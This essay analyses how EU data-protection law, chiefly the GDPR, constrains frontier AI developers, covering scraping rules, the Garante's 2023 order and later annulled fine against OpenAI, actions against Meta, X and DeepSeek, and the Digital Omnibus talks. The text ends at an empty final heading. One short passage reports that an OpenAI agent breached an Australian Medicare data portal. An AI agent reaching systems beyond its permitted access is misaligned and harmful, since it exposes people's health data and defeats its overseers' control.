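# Privacy and data-protection law as an early brake on frontier AI models

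## What data-protection law can demand of an AI developer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. An independent public body called a data-protection authority enforces it in each EU country. The heads of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common interpretations and settles disputes between them. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before chatbots were widely used, and it has applied since May 2018. The language models behind chatbots learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it copied from the web, and web text contains a great deal of personal data.

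Privacy regulators were among the first officials with legal power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks. People who campaign to prevent AI from causing mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control may wonder whether privacy enforcement could restrain frontier developers. An authority might block a product in one country, change how a developer handles data, or slow the development of more capable models. It has a much firmer legal basis for some of these than for others.

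### Why public text counts

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data with no exception for information that is already public. Its definition of "processing" is just as broad and includes collecting, storing, using and disclosing data. A scraper, a program that copies web pages automatically, processes personal data as soon as it saves a page with someone's name on it. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, apply this reading to AI training. Where a dataset mixes personal and other data, the GDPR covers the personal part.

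The GDPR can apply to AI developers based outside the EU. If a developer has an EU office and processes data in the context of that office's activities, the GDPR applies wherever the servers are. If it has no EU office, Article 3(2) applies the GDPR to its processing of data about people in the Union when that processing relates to offering them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A Californian company that offers its chatbot to users in Austria is therefore covered at least for what those users type.

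Article 3(2) does not settle whether the "offering" rule covers training, which happens months before the offer and elsewhere. Training arguably relates to the offer because it produces the model being offered. But the people whose data is on the scraped pages may never use the chatbot, and before release there may be no offer at all. A developer with no EU office that kept a model for internal use would have a fair case that the rule did not cover it.

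### One web page, from scraping to erasure

Suppose an Austrian newspaper reports online that a vet, Marta Lindner, complained to her professional body about a colleague, who then lost his licence. An American developer with no EU office, but with a chatbot on sale in Austria, scrapes the article. (Lindner, the article and the developer are invented.)

The developer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before it copies the page. Consent is impractical because the developer has no contact with Lindner, and it cannot infer consent from the newspaper's failure to post a robots.txt file, the standard way to tell crawlers to keep out. Contract, legal duty, vital interests and public task are also poorly suited. That leaves legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent on conditions set out below. The developer must also practise data minimisation, collecting only what it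 needs. The EDPB expects it to set collection criteria in advance, filter out items such as phone numbers and skip sites whose operators clearly object to scraping.

Under Article 14, which covers transparency, the developer has at most a month to tell Lindner what data it holds, why, on what legal basis and from what source. The EDPB accepts that the exception for disproportionate effort can cover a scrape of thousands or millions of people whom the developer has no means of contacting. The developer must then publish the information instead, listing its sources as fully as it can. But a company that fine-tunes a model on recent posts by 5,000 forum members, with their names and email addresses attached, must write to each of them.

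Training is a further act of processing and needs its own legal basis. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and some trace of the article may remain in them.

A year later a user asks the chatbot about Lindner, and it answers that she lost her licence. The article was correct, but the model has confused the two vets. The duty of accuracy in Article 5 obliges the developer to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and the EDPB extends this to the output of a model that is expected to produce personal data. Lindner can demand rectification under Article 16.

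She can also object under Article 21 whenever the developer relies on legitimate interest. The developer must then stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. If it cannot, or if the processing was unlawful from the start, Article 17 entitles her to erasure, subject to exceptions such as freedom of expression. The developer has one month to respond, or three in complex cases.

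A developer can easily delete the article from a stored dataset, but the EDPB concedes that, with present techniques, a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The developer could block the false answer with an output filter and leave the article out of the next training run, but neither step removes anything from the existing parameters. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law blog Privacy World, welcomed the EDPB's admission but complained that the board had not always adjusted its requirements to reflect this limitation.

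The developer's position would be much worse if the article had mentioned Lindner's cancer treatment, because Article 9 bars anyone from processing health data without a special exception. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Read literally, that ruling would cover almost any web-scale dataset. Under the EDPB's draft, which borrows from a 2019 judgment on search engines, the ban may apply to sensitive data that a developer picks up incidentally only within the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". To qualify for this narrower ban, the developer has to filter data before collection, delete any sensitive data that gets through, test the model against extraction and monitor its answers. If the draft is adopted as it stands,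 the provision with the most potential to stop large-scale training would instead require these precautions.

### The legitimate-interest test

To rely on legitimate interest, the developer must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and Lindner's interests and rights must not override it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board's main text on AI models, covers each condition in turn.

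The developer in the example easily passes the first test, since the EDPB gives a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. The processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would serve equally well, and a model can learn how German news prose works without learning who Marta Lindner is. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones where the substance of the data does not matter, and mentions language-model training as an example. A developer that wants its chatbot to answer questions about real people would reply that the substance does matter.

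Most of the argument would be about the balancing of interests. The developer could point out that the article was freely accessible and concerned Lindner's profession rather than her private life. But she did not publish it herself, has no relationship with the developer and may not know the page exists. She therefore had little reason to expect this use, and even less if the newspaper barred crawlers. The developer can improve its position by adding safeguards the law does not already require, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts.

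In one example from the EDPB's scraping guidelines, a company that gathers voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards, fails the balancing test. In another, a text developer generally passes if it uses only freely accessible pages whose subjects clearly made the content public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation and names its sources. Lindner's article falls between these examples, and an authority could decide either way.

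The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, complained that the board had listed many things a developer might try while guaranteeing that none would suffice. He argued that the threat of discretionary fines deters investment even if no authority ever bans anything. If he is right, the GDPR slows some AI work even without enforcement. His essay doesn't estimate how large this effect is, and his main example is a start-up choosing to avoid the EU rather than a frontier developer shelving a model. The law may also change. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

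### What happens to a model already trained

Running a finished model falls outside the GDPR if the model is anonymous, meaning that it no longer contains personal data. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract their data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Wrong information also counts, so the false answer about Lindner would be evidence against the developer.

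The developer bears the burden of proof and has to document its design choices and its tests against known attacks, such as attempts to make the model repeat training text. An authority may demand less of the developer if only employees can access the model than if anyone can query it.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one holder but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm summary, traces this change to a Court of Justice ruling and notes that the draft would replace the 2014 guidance on which the board's AI opinion relied. If the draft is adopted, a business that only sends queries to a model might be able to treat the model as anonymous even when its developer could not.

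Suppose now that an authority finds the training unlawful. The consequences in the EDPB's opinion depend on what the model retains and who runs it:

- If the model retains personal data and the developer itself runs it, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes later use unlawful. Where the developer relies on legitimate interest for that use, the breach counts in the balancing.
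- If another company runs such a model, that company should have checked, before using it, whether the developer built it unlawfully. It can hardly plead ignorance once an authority or court has ruled.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the breach should not affect its later operation. The authority can still act against the original collection and training.

National law can be stricter. The board noted that Italy's data-protection code forbids using data processed in breach of the rules.

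According to the EDPB, an authority can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset and, as a late resort where that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate to the harm, the gravity of the breach and the cost of complying, and the authority may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. The proportionality requirement is a serious obstacle to ordering the deletion of a model that was very expensive to build and contains a small share of unlawful data.

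### The powers, from mildest to most severe

Article 58 gives every authority the same basic powers. The order below is rough, since a large fine may hurt a company less than a short ban.

| Power | What the authority could do in the Lindner case |
|---|---|
| Information and access | Demand records of the training data, audit the developer, inspect premises and equipment |
| Warning or reprimand | Warn that planned scraping is likely to break the law, or censure past scraping |
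| Order to comply | Make the developer answer Lindner's request or change its practices by a set date |
| Limitation or ban | Stop some or all processing, for a time or permanently |
| Erasure | Order deletion of the article, the dataset or, on the EDPB's reading, the model |
| Fine | Impose a penalty on top of the other measures or in place of them |

The maximum fine for breaching organisational duties, such as security or impact assessments, is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaching the basic principles, the legal-basis rules or people's rights, or for defying an authority's order. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. The company can challenge any binding decision in court.

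### Which authority acts

The GDPR's one-stop-shop prevents a chatbot available across the EU from being investigated separately in every member state. Under Article 56, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on its cross-border processing. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a decision that binds them all.

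Other authorities can still act in some cases. An authority may handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there, but it must first notify the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB for a binding decision, which is due within two weeks. If the company has no EU establishment, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act alone on its own territory, as the Garante did against OpenAI in 2023.

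### Training, release and capability

A data-protection authority can intervene directly in training by demanding to see the datasets, banning the use of personal data for training, or ordering the erasure of a dataset or model. The GDPR also requires a developer planning high-risk processing to assess the impact first. If the assessment shows a high risk that the developer has not mitigated, it must consult the authority before starting. The authority then has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can use any of its powers, including a ban. On paper, this is the closest the GDPR comes to a check before a training run, but it depends on the developer's own assessment. A developer that finds its safeguards adequate does not have to consult the authority.

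Authorities can restrict a model's release more easily than its training. A chatbot processes its users' data continuously and on the authority's own territory, so a limitation order can take it offline within days. Such an order need not affect the underlying model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that Italy restricted ChatGPT as a service when the disputed data might already have been embedded in the model. A ban on training with personal data would affect the model's development, but a developer could try to continue with synthetic text or text stripped of names. Austrian inspectors also cannot enter a data centre in Texas, so their leverage there is limited to fines and access to the European market.

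These powers are triggered by personal data and risks to the people concerned, not by how capable a model is. The GDPR has no threshold for computing power and no test for dangerous abilities. A small model trained on scraped patient forums could trigger every power in the table, while a far more capable one trained on text with no personal data would trigger none until people began typing into it. Capability can matter only once a case is under way. The EDPB allows authorities weighing a developer's legitimate interest to consider whether it has guarded against misuse of its model for deepfakes, phishing or manipulation. An authority can therefore ask about some dangerous uses, but only as part of deciding whether the developer may process someone's data.

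## Italy's case against OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a bug in the service showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Over nine hours, the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The breach potentially affected 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the regulator eventually fined OpenAI.

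OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Three days later it reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Dublin. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry.

### The emergency order

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112, a temporary limitation on OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The breach had started the inquiry, but the order had four broader grounds. OpenAI had not properly told users, or anyone else whose data it collected, what it was doing with that data. It had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Nothing stopped children under the minimum age of 13 from signing up.

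The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to commentators who called this a block on ChatGPT, because the Garante had limited the processing of data, not the service itself. The distinction made little practical difference, since a chatbot cannot answer Italian users without processing what they type. OpenAI cut off access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

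Read literally, the order went further than the block, because it covered data about anyone in Italy. It would have applied to a question typed in Paris about a dentist in Rome. OpenAI kept the same models running outside Italy, and the Garante did not insist on the wider reading. By 12 April, Garante Privacy's press statement *ChatGPT* (2023) described the order as a limit on processing Italian users' data.

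Critics soon said the order was poorly reasoned. On 2 April the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained in a mailing-list message, which Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply, that Stanzione had claimed the matter was too urgent for the Garante's board to meet but had not explained why. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the board ratified the order on 8 April. The ratification addressed the complaint that Stanzione had acted alone, but not the one about missing reasons.

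The breach was a weak reason for urgency, because OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days earlier and the Garante later rated the failure to report the breach as a minor infringement. The lack of an age check was a better reason, because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy that March and OpenAI could not tell how many were children.

### How Italian programmers coped

The sudden loss of ChatGPT in one country gave economists a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published two studies using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries, and compared how it changed in Italy and elsewhere over the same hours after the announcement. Italian output fell by around 50%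 in the first two business days and then recovered.

The recovery was probably due in part to people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, with an estimate of what they would have been without the block. They found that Italians' use of tools to bypass internet restrictions rose significantly.

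Their second study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the daily quality as well as quantity of their code. Its results were more mixed. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The 50% figure is hard to take as the value of ChatGPT to a programmer. The study compares Italians with other Europeans, not people who used ChatGPT with people who did not, and a halving of output is a surprisingly large effect for a four-month-old tool. Italian programmers may also have lost some time finding a way around the block. Both studies measure what happened to people who used a product. They contain no evidence about the development of AI models, and OpenAI's researchers in California kept their access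 throughout.

### Nine conditions for coming back

OpenAI offered to cooperate and sent the Garante a letter of commitments. On 11 April the Garante issued order no. 114, which suspended the limitation subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Added a policy on training to its privacy pages and help centre |
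| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to training on data about them from third parties | Added an online form for objections and erasure requests in Europe, alongside an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false output about them, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible | Said it was still researching correction, and took requests through the same form and address |
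| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest | Offered an opt-out form |
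| 7. Add an age gate to exclude minors, using the age they declare | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent. Existing users had to make a similar declaration |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and put it into effect by 30 September | Hired the firm Yoti to check ages in Italy by selfie, identity document or credit card |
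| 9. Run an information campaign, on terms agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers, without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, the day OpenAI reported on the first seven conditions. The Associated Press headline, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023), slightly overstated OpenAI's compliance, though the Garante accepted the return. The Garante had asked OpenAI to keep out all minors, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante had also asked for a way to correct false statements, which OpenAI did not yet have.

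Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argued in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. That is largely right, though the opt-out for users was partly in place already. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to refuse training on their chats since the launch by contacting support, and since February 2023 through an online form. But it conceded that non-users had no way to object until the Garante intervened. The age gate and the notice to non-users also came after the order.

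None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to pause training, retrain a model or delete one. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. When OpenAI grants an erasure request, it keeps the person's data out of ChatGPT's answers and later training. The order therefore had some effect on future training data, but only to the extent that people requested erasure.

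### The €15 million fine

The investigation continued after the service came back. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, on 15 February, the Irish DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante nevertheless kept most of the case, and on 2 November it adopted decision no. 755, with five findings against OpenAI:

- It had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante. Telling the Irish authority was not enough, because OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time.
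- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. Its first draft assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.
- Its privacy policy was available only in English, was hard to find before signing up, and did not tell users or non-users about the use of their data for training.
- It had no means of checking users' ages.
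- It had disobeyed condition 9. The Garante had not agreed to the newspaper campaign, which was also too small and too brief to reach the public.

The €15 million fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly €948 million. The Garante attributed €9 million to the second, third and fourth findings together, €5.68 million (more than a third of the total) to the inadequate campaign, and €320,000 (about 2%) to the unreported breach that began the case. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante took the company's cooperation into account in setting the fine, according to its 20 December announcement, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024).

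OpenAI had argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered its "research preview" and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that a company offers a service through its own actions, whether or not it expects customers. ChatGPT was free, online and easy to use, and OpenAI's lawyers had begun work on an assessment of its legal basis on 11 January 2023. The Garante dated EU jurisdiction from ChatGPT's launch, and no earlier. It penalised OpenAI for lacking a documented legal basis by then, not for the scraping and training it had already done in the United States. The decision therefore did not support the idea that European law had applied to the training run itself.

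The Garante also did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model like GPT-4, or whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breached the duty of accuracy. It regarded both as continuing matters and referred them to the Irish DPC. Rulings on these questions could have forced changes to the models, whereas the findings the Garante kept concerned paperwork, notices, age checks and compliance with its own order.

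Christakis questioned the size of the fine because it was not far below the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance. But he found the underlying breaches difficult to contest.

### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. In March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

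The first ground, that the one-stop-shop gave Ireland jurisdiction, was enough to decide the case. The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that acquires its first EU establishment while another authority is investigating it. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which said that a pending case then passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. OpenAI's Irish establishment dated from 15 February 2024, and the Garante did not reach its decision until November. The Garante should therefore have sent the entire case to the Irish authority.

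The Garante argued that the EDPB's opinion concerned infringements still in progress, whereas those it had punished ended before February 2024. The opinion does describe its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, but the judge held that this word only noted where the problem arises most often and did not exclude other cases. The judge also reasoned that the Garante's approach would require an authority to decide whether an infringement had ended, a question of substance, before establishing whether it had the power to rule on the case. It would also divide a single investigation between countries, as had happened here. The judge added that other national authorities had sent their own OpenAI files to Ireland.

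The judge did not examine the other nine grounds, which included when the GDPR began to apply to OpenAI, the legal basis for training and the size of the fine. OpenAI won, but the judge did not rule that it had complied with the law.

The judgment also did not affect the 2023 emergency order, since OpenAI had challenged only decision 755. Its reasoning applies to companies that acquire an EU establishment before a final decision, and the judge noted that even then Article 66 allows other authorities to take urgent provisional measures. A national authority could still issue an emergency order against a developer with no EU office, as the Garante did in March 2023. But a later fine would be much harder to defend if the developer opened an EU office before the final decision.

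### Whether anyone can still punish the launch

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data-protection lawyer, presents the main objection to the ruling. They argue that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could have it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct around the launch was over before it had one in Ireland. For example, the deadline for reporting the breach that OpenAI failed to report expired on 23 March 2023, the day before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary. If Italy has lost the power to punish that failure and Ireland never had it, neither country can penalise OpenAI for it.

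Other companies could exploit the same gap. A developer under investigation in a dozen countries could open a genuine EU office, have it recognised shortly before the first fine, and halt every pending case. Christakis and Monga think the Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) takes a calmer view, that the case has simply moved to the Irish DPC, which will presumably deal with the substance. The EDPB's opinion supports this reading. It says that proceedings continue under the new lead authority, and the EDPB favoured a cut-off at the final decision partly to reduce the risk that no authority would take a case. But an opinion cannot give Ireland power over the earlier conduct if Article 56 does not. The objection is therefore serious for the completed infringements, but much weaker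 for training on the basis of legitimate interest and for ChatGPT's inaccuracies, which the Garante had already referred to Ireland as continuing matters.

Investigations elsewhere in Europe have produced even less. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report offered only preliminary views. Christakis recalls that shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country announced that their own decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. But by March 2026, he noted in Cross-Border Data Forum, neither the Irish DPC nor any other authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

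When PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) described the dispute in June, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. Later news coverage shows no sign of an appeal, although one could have gone unreported. ADVANT Nctm cited no Irish decision on the files in Dublin that month, and said only that one was expected.

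## Actions against other developers and the rewriting of the law

The Irish DPC, which now holds the OpenAI files, has gone further with Meta and X. In 2024 it got both companies to stop training on certain posts by European users. Italy's Garante moved against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. The table covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

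| Authority and company | What stopped | For how long | What the company changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish DPC, Meta | Training language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EEA | June 2024 to May 2025 | Clearer notices, easier objection, de-identified data, output filters | Training resumed |
| Irish DPC, X | Training the Grok chatbot on a set of EEA users' public posts | Since August 2024, permanently | Gave up using those posts | Court case closed in September 2024, formal inquiry opened in April 2025 |
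| Garante, DeepSeek | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Since January 2025 | Nothing that ended the ban | Still banned in March 2026 |

### Meta's eleven-month pause

Meta planned to train its language models on what adults in the EEA had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Its EU headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was its lead authority. Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause the plan without an order from the DPC, after what Christakis, in Cross-Border Data Forum, calls intensive engagement.

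The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common position, and the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 that December. Meanwhile, Meta rewrote its notices to users, improved its process for objecting, and added safeguards to de-identify the data and filter the models' output. It started training on the posts in May 2025.

Meta still trained on the public posts of people who did not object, which was central to its plan, so Christakis seems generous in writing that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. The pause was arguably a bigger achievement than the conditions, because it kept a large, clearly defined body of text out of training for most of a year.

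Christakis offers no evidence that this delayed Meta's leading model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a month into the pause, and Llama 4 in April 2025, a month before the pause ended, so the company could clearly build new models without the posts. The pause may still have delayed these models somewhat, or made them weaker on European languages and local topics.

### Grok and the Irish High Court

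X, Elon Musk's social network, had already begun using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In August 2024 the DPC urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop this. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to suspend the processing and made the commitment permanent in September, and the case ended.

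Under its permanent commitment, X gave up only the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the DPC's announcement that August. The court never ruled on whether training on public posts was lawful.

Meta had paused before training on the posts, but X had already been processing them for three months when the DPC intervened. Since developers can't easily remove data from a trained model, an authority that intervenes after training has started may secure a promise about the dataset but leave the model unchanged. Christakis does not mention any deletion, retraining or delay of Grok, and xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, while the case was still open.

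The DPC has since announced two formal inquiries into Grok. The first, announced in April 2025, concerns X's use of public posts to train the chatbot. It could settle the question that the court case left open and lead to a binding order about what data X may use to train its models. The second, announced in February 2026, concerns sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok.

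### DeepSeek's absence from Italy

The Garante acted against DeepSeek much as it had against OpenAI in 2023, ordering it to immediately limit its processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI had negotiated and was back within about four weeks. DeepSeek, according to the Garante, replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. More than a year after the order, Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the ban continued and that the service was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

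A ban like this can pressure a developer only as much as the developer wants the market. DeepSeek also publishes the parameters of its models for anyone to download, so another company could run one in Italy without sending any data to DeepSeek. There is no sign that the order delayed training in China, and DeepSeek released newer models while the order was in force.

### Advice before enforcement

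Most contact between the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and AI developers is probably much less dramatic. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes how one of its units supervised the AI products of multinational technology companies from 2021 to 2025. This supervision consists of monitoring and consultation outside complaints and formal inquiries. Companies take part voluntarily, and the DPC tries to influence a product's design before the company starts processing any data. The number of these AI engagements rose significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI.

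Because the report covers supervision, its totals do not measure enforcement or show the ratio between the two. However, the DPC's short formal record suggests that it advises far more than it punishes. It made a court application against X and opened inquiries into Grok, but had issued no final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

Advice can still be useful. The DPC says it aims to identify significant risks before a product reaches the European market, which a fine imposed two years later cannot do. But it is concerned with data-protection risks. The report's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. A developer could follow all of this advice and still release a more capable model on schedule.

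Britain's regulator, the Information Commission, works in a similar way. On 8 October 2026 it announced commitments from the largest model providers to improve data protection, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*. The regulator also set out what it expects of developers and asked for evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Authorities have some reason to prefer agreements, which companies are unlikely to challenge in court. Days before the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Luxembourg judges largely accepted that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. However, agreements set no precedent, so other developers learn what Meta accepted but not what the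 law requires of them.

Agents may bring privacy regulators a different kind of case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His response was political and does not show that Australia's privacy regulator has acted.

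### The Commission's Article 88c

The DPC's position against Meta and X was stronger because it was unclear whether legitimate interest covered training on people's posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a two-part Digital Omnibus that would remove much of that doubt. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

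The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which a company could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. Developers already rely on this legal basis, and the EDPB acknowledges that private companies often use it for scraping. Article 88c would have written the practice into law, with safeguards for children, data minimisation and transparency. It also included an unconditional right to object, so a developer could not have refused an objection by showing compelling grounds.

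### How the article disappeared and came back

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, initially rejected Article 88c, explicitly opposing it in a draft of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final, but it was not. Nor would rejection have ended such use, because developers could have gone on claiming legitimate interest under Article 6, with the same uncertainty as before. The governments were also stricter than the privacy authorities, since the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor had supported the idea in February on condition that the law included safeguards.

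On 21 May the Cypriot presidency of the Council circulated another draft without the AI provision. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the draft deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including this one. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had revived the provision as Article 88 bis. ETUCE, Europe's federation of teaching unions, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the Irish version had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object.

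The draft of 2 October restored a right to object, but some governments were still unhappy. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real people's data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is technology-neutral and should not contain a special rule for AI (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but reached agreement on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

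*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the deal. Germany's complaints included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, and its vote was not a defence of privacy. A month earlier, noyb, the Vienna privacy group founded by Max Schrems, had reported in *KI* (2026) that Germany wanted to go further than the Irish draft and restrict people's rights to obtain information from AI companies and have false data corrected.

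### What the Council's version would change

Article 88 bis keeps the central idea of Article 88c. According to Cornelißen's account of the agreed text, a company may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

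The rules for sensitive data, such as health records, are tighter. The exception covers only sensitive data whose presence in the training set is "incidental and residual", a limit the Council of the EU had suggested in an April note, before the broader AI article came back. A company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

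The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or false names replace real names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The GDPR might therefore not apply to pseudonymised text that a developer buys, although it would apply again if the developer passed the text to someone who could identify those people.

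The ordinary rules would barely change for Marta Lindner, the invented vet whose story a developer scraped from a newspaper. She could object to the use of the article, and the developer could still answer that it had compelling grounds. If the article mentioned her cancer treatment, the developer would have a clearer defence than it has now. It could argue that it picked up the detail by accident, provided it deleted or suppressed the detail once it found it.

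### Whether the safeguards are real

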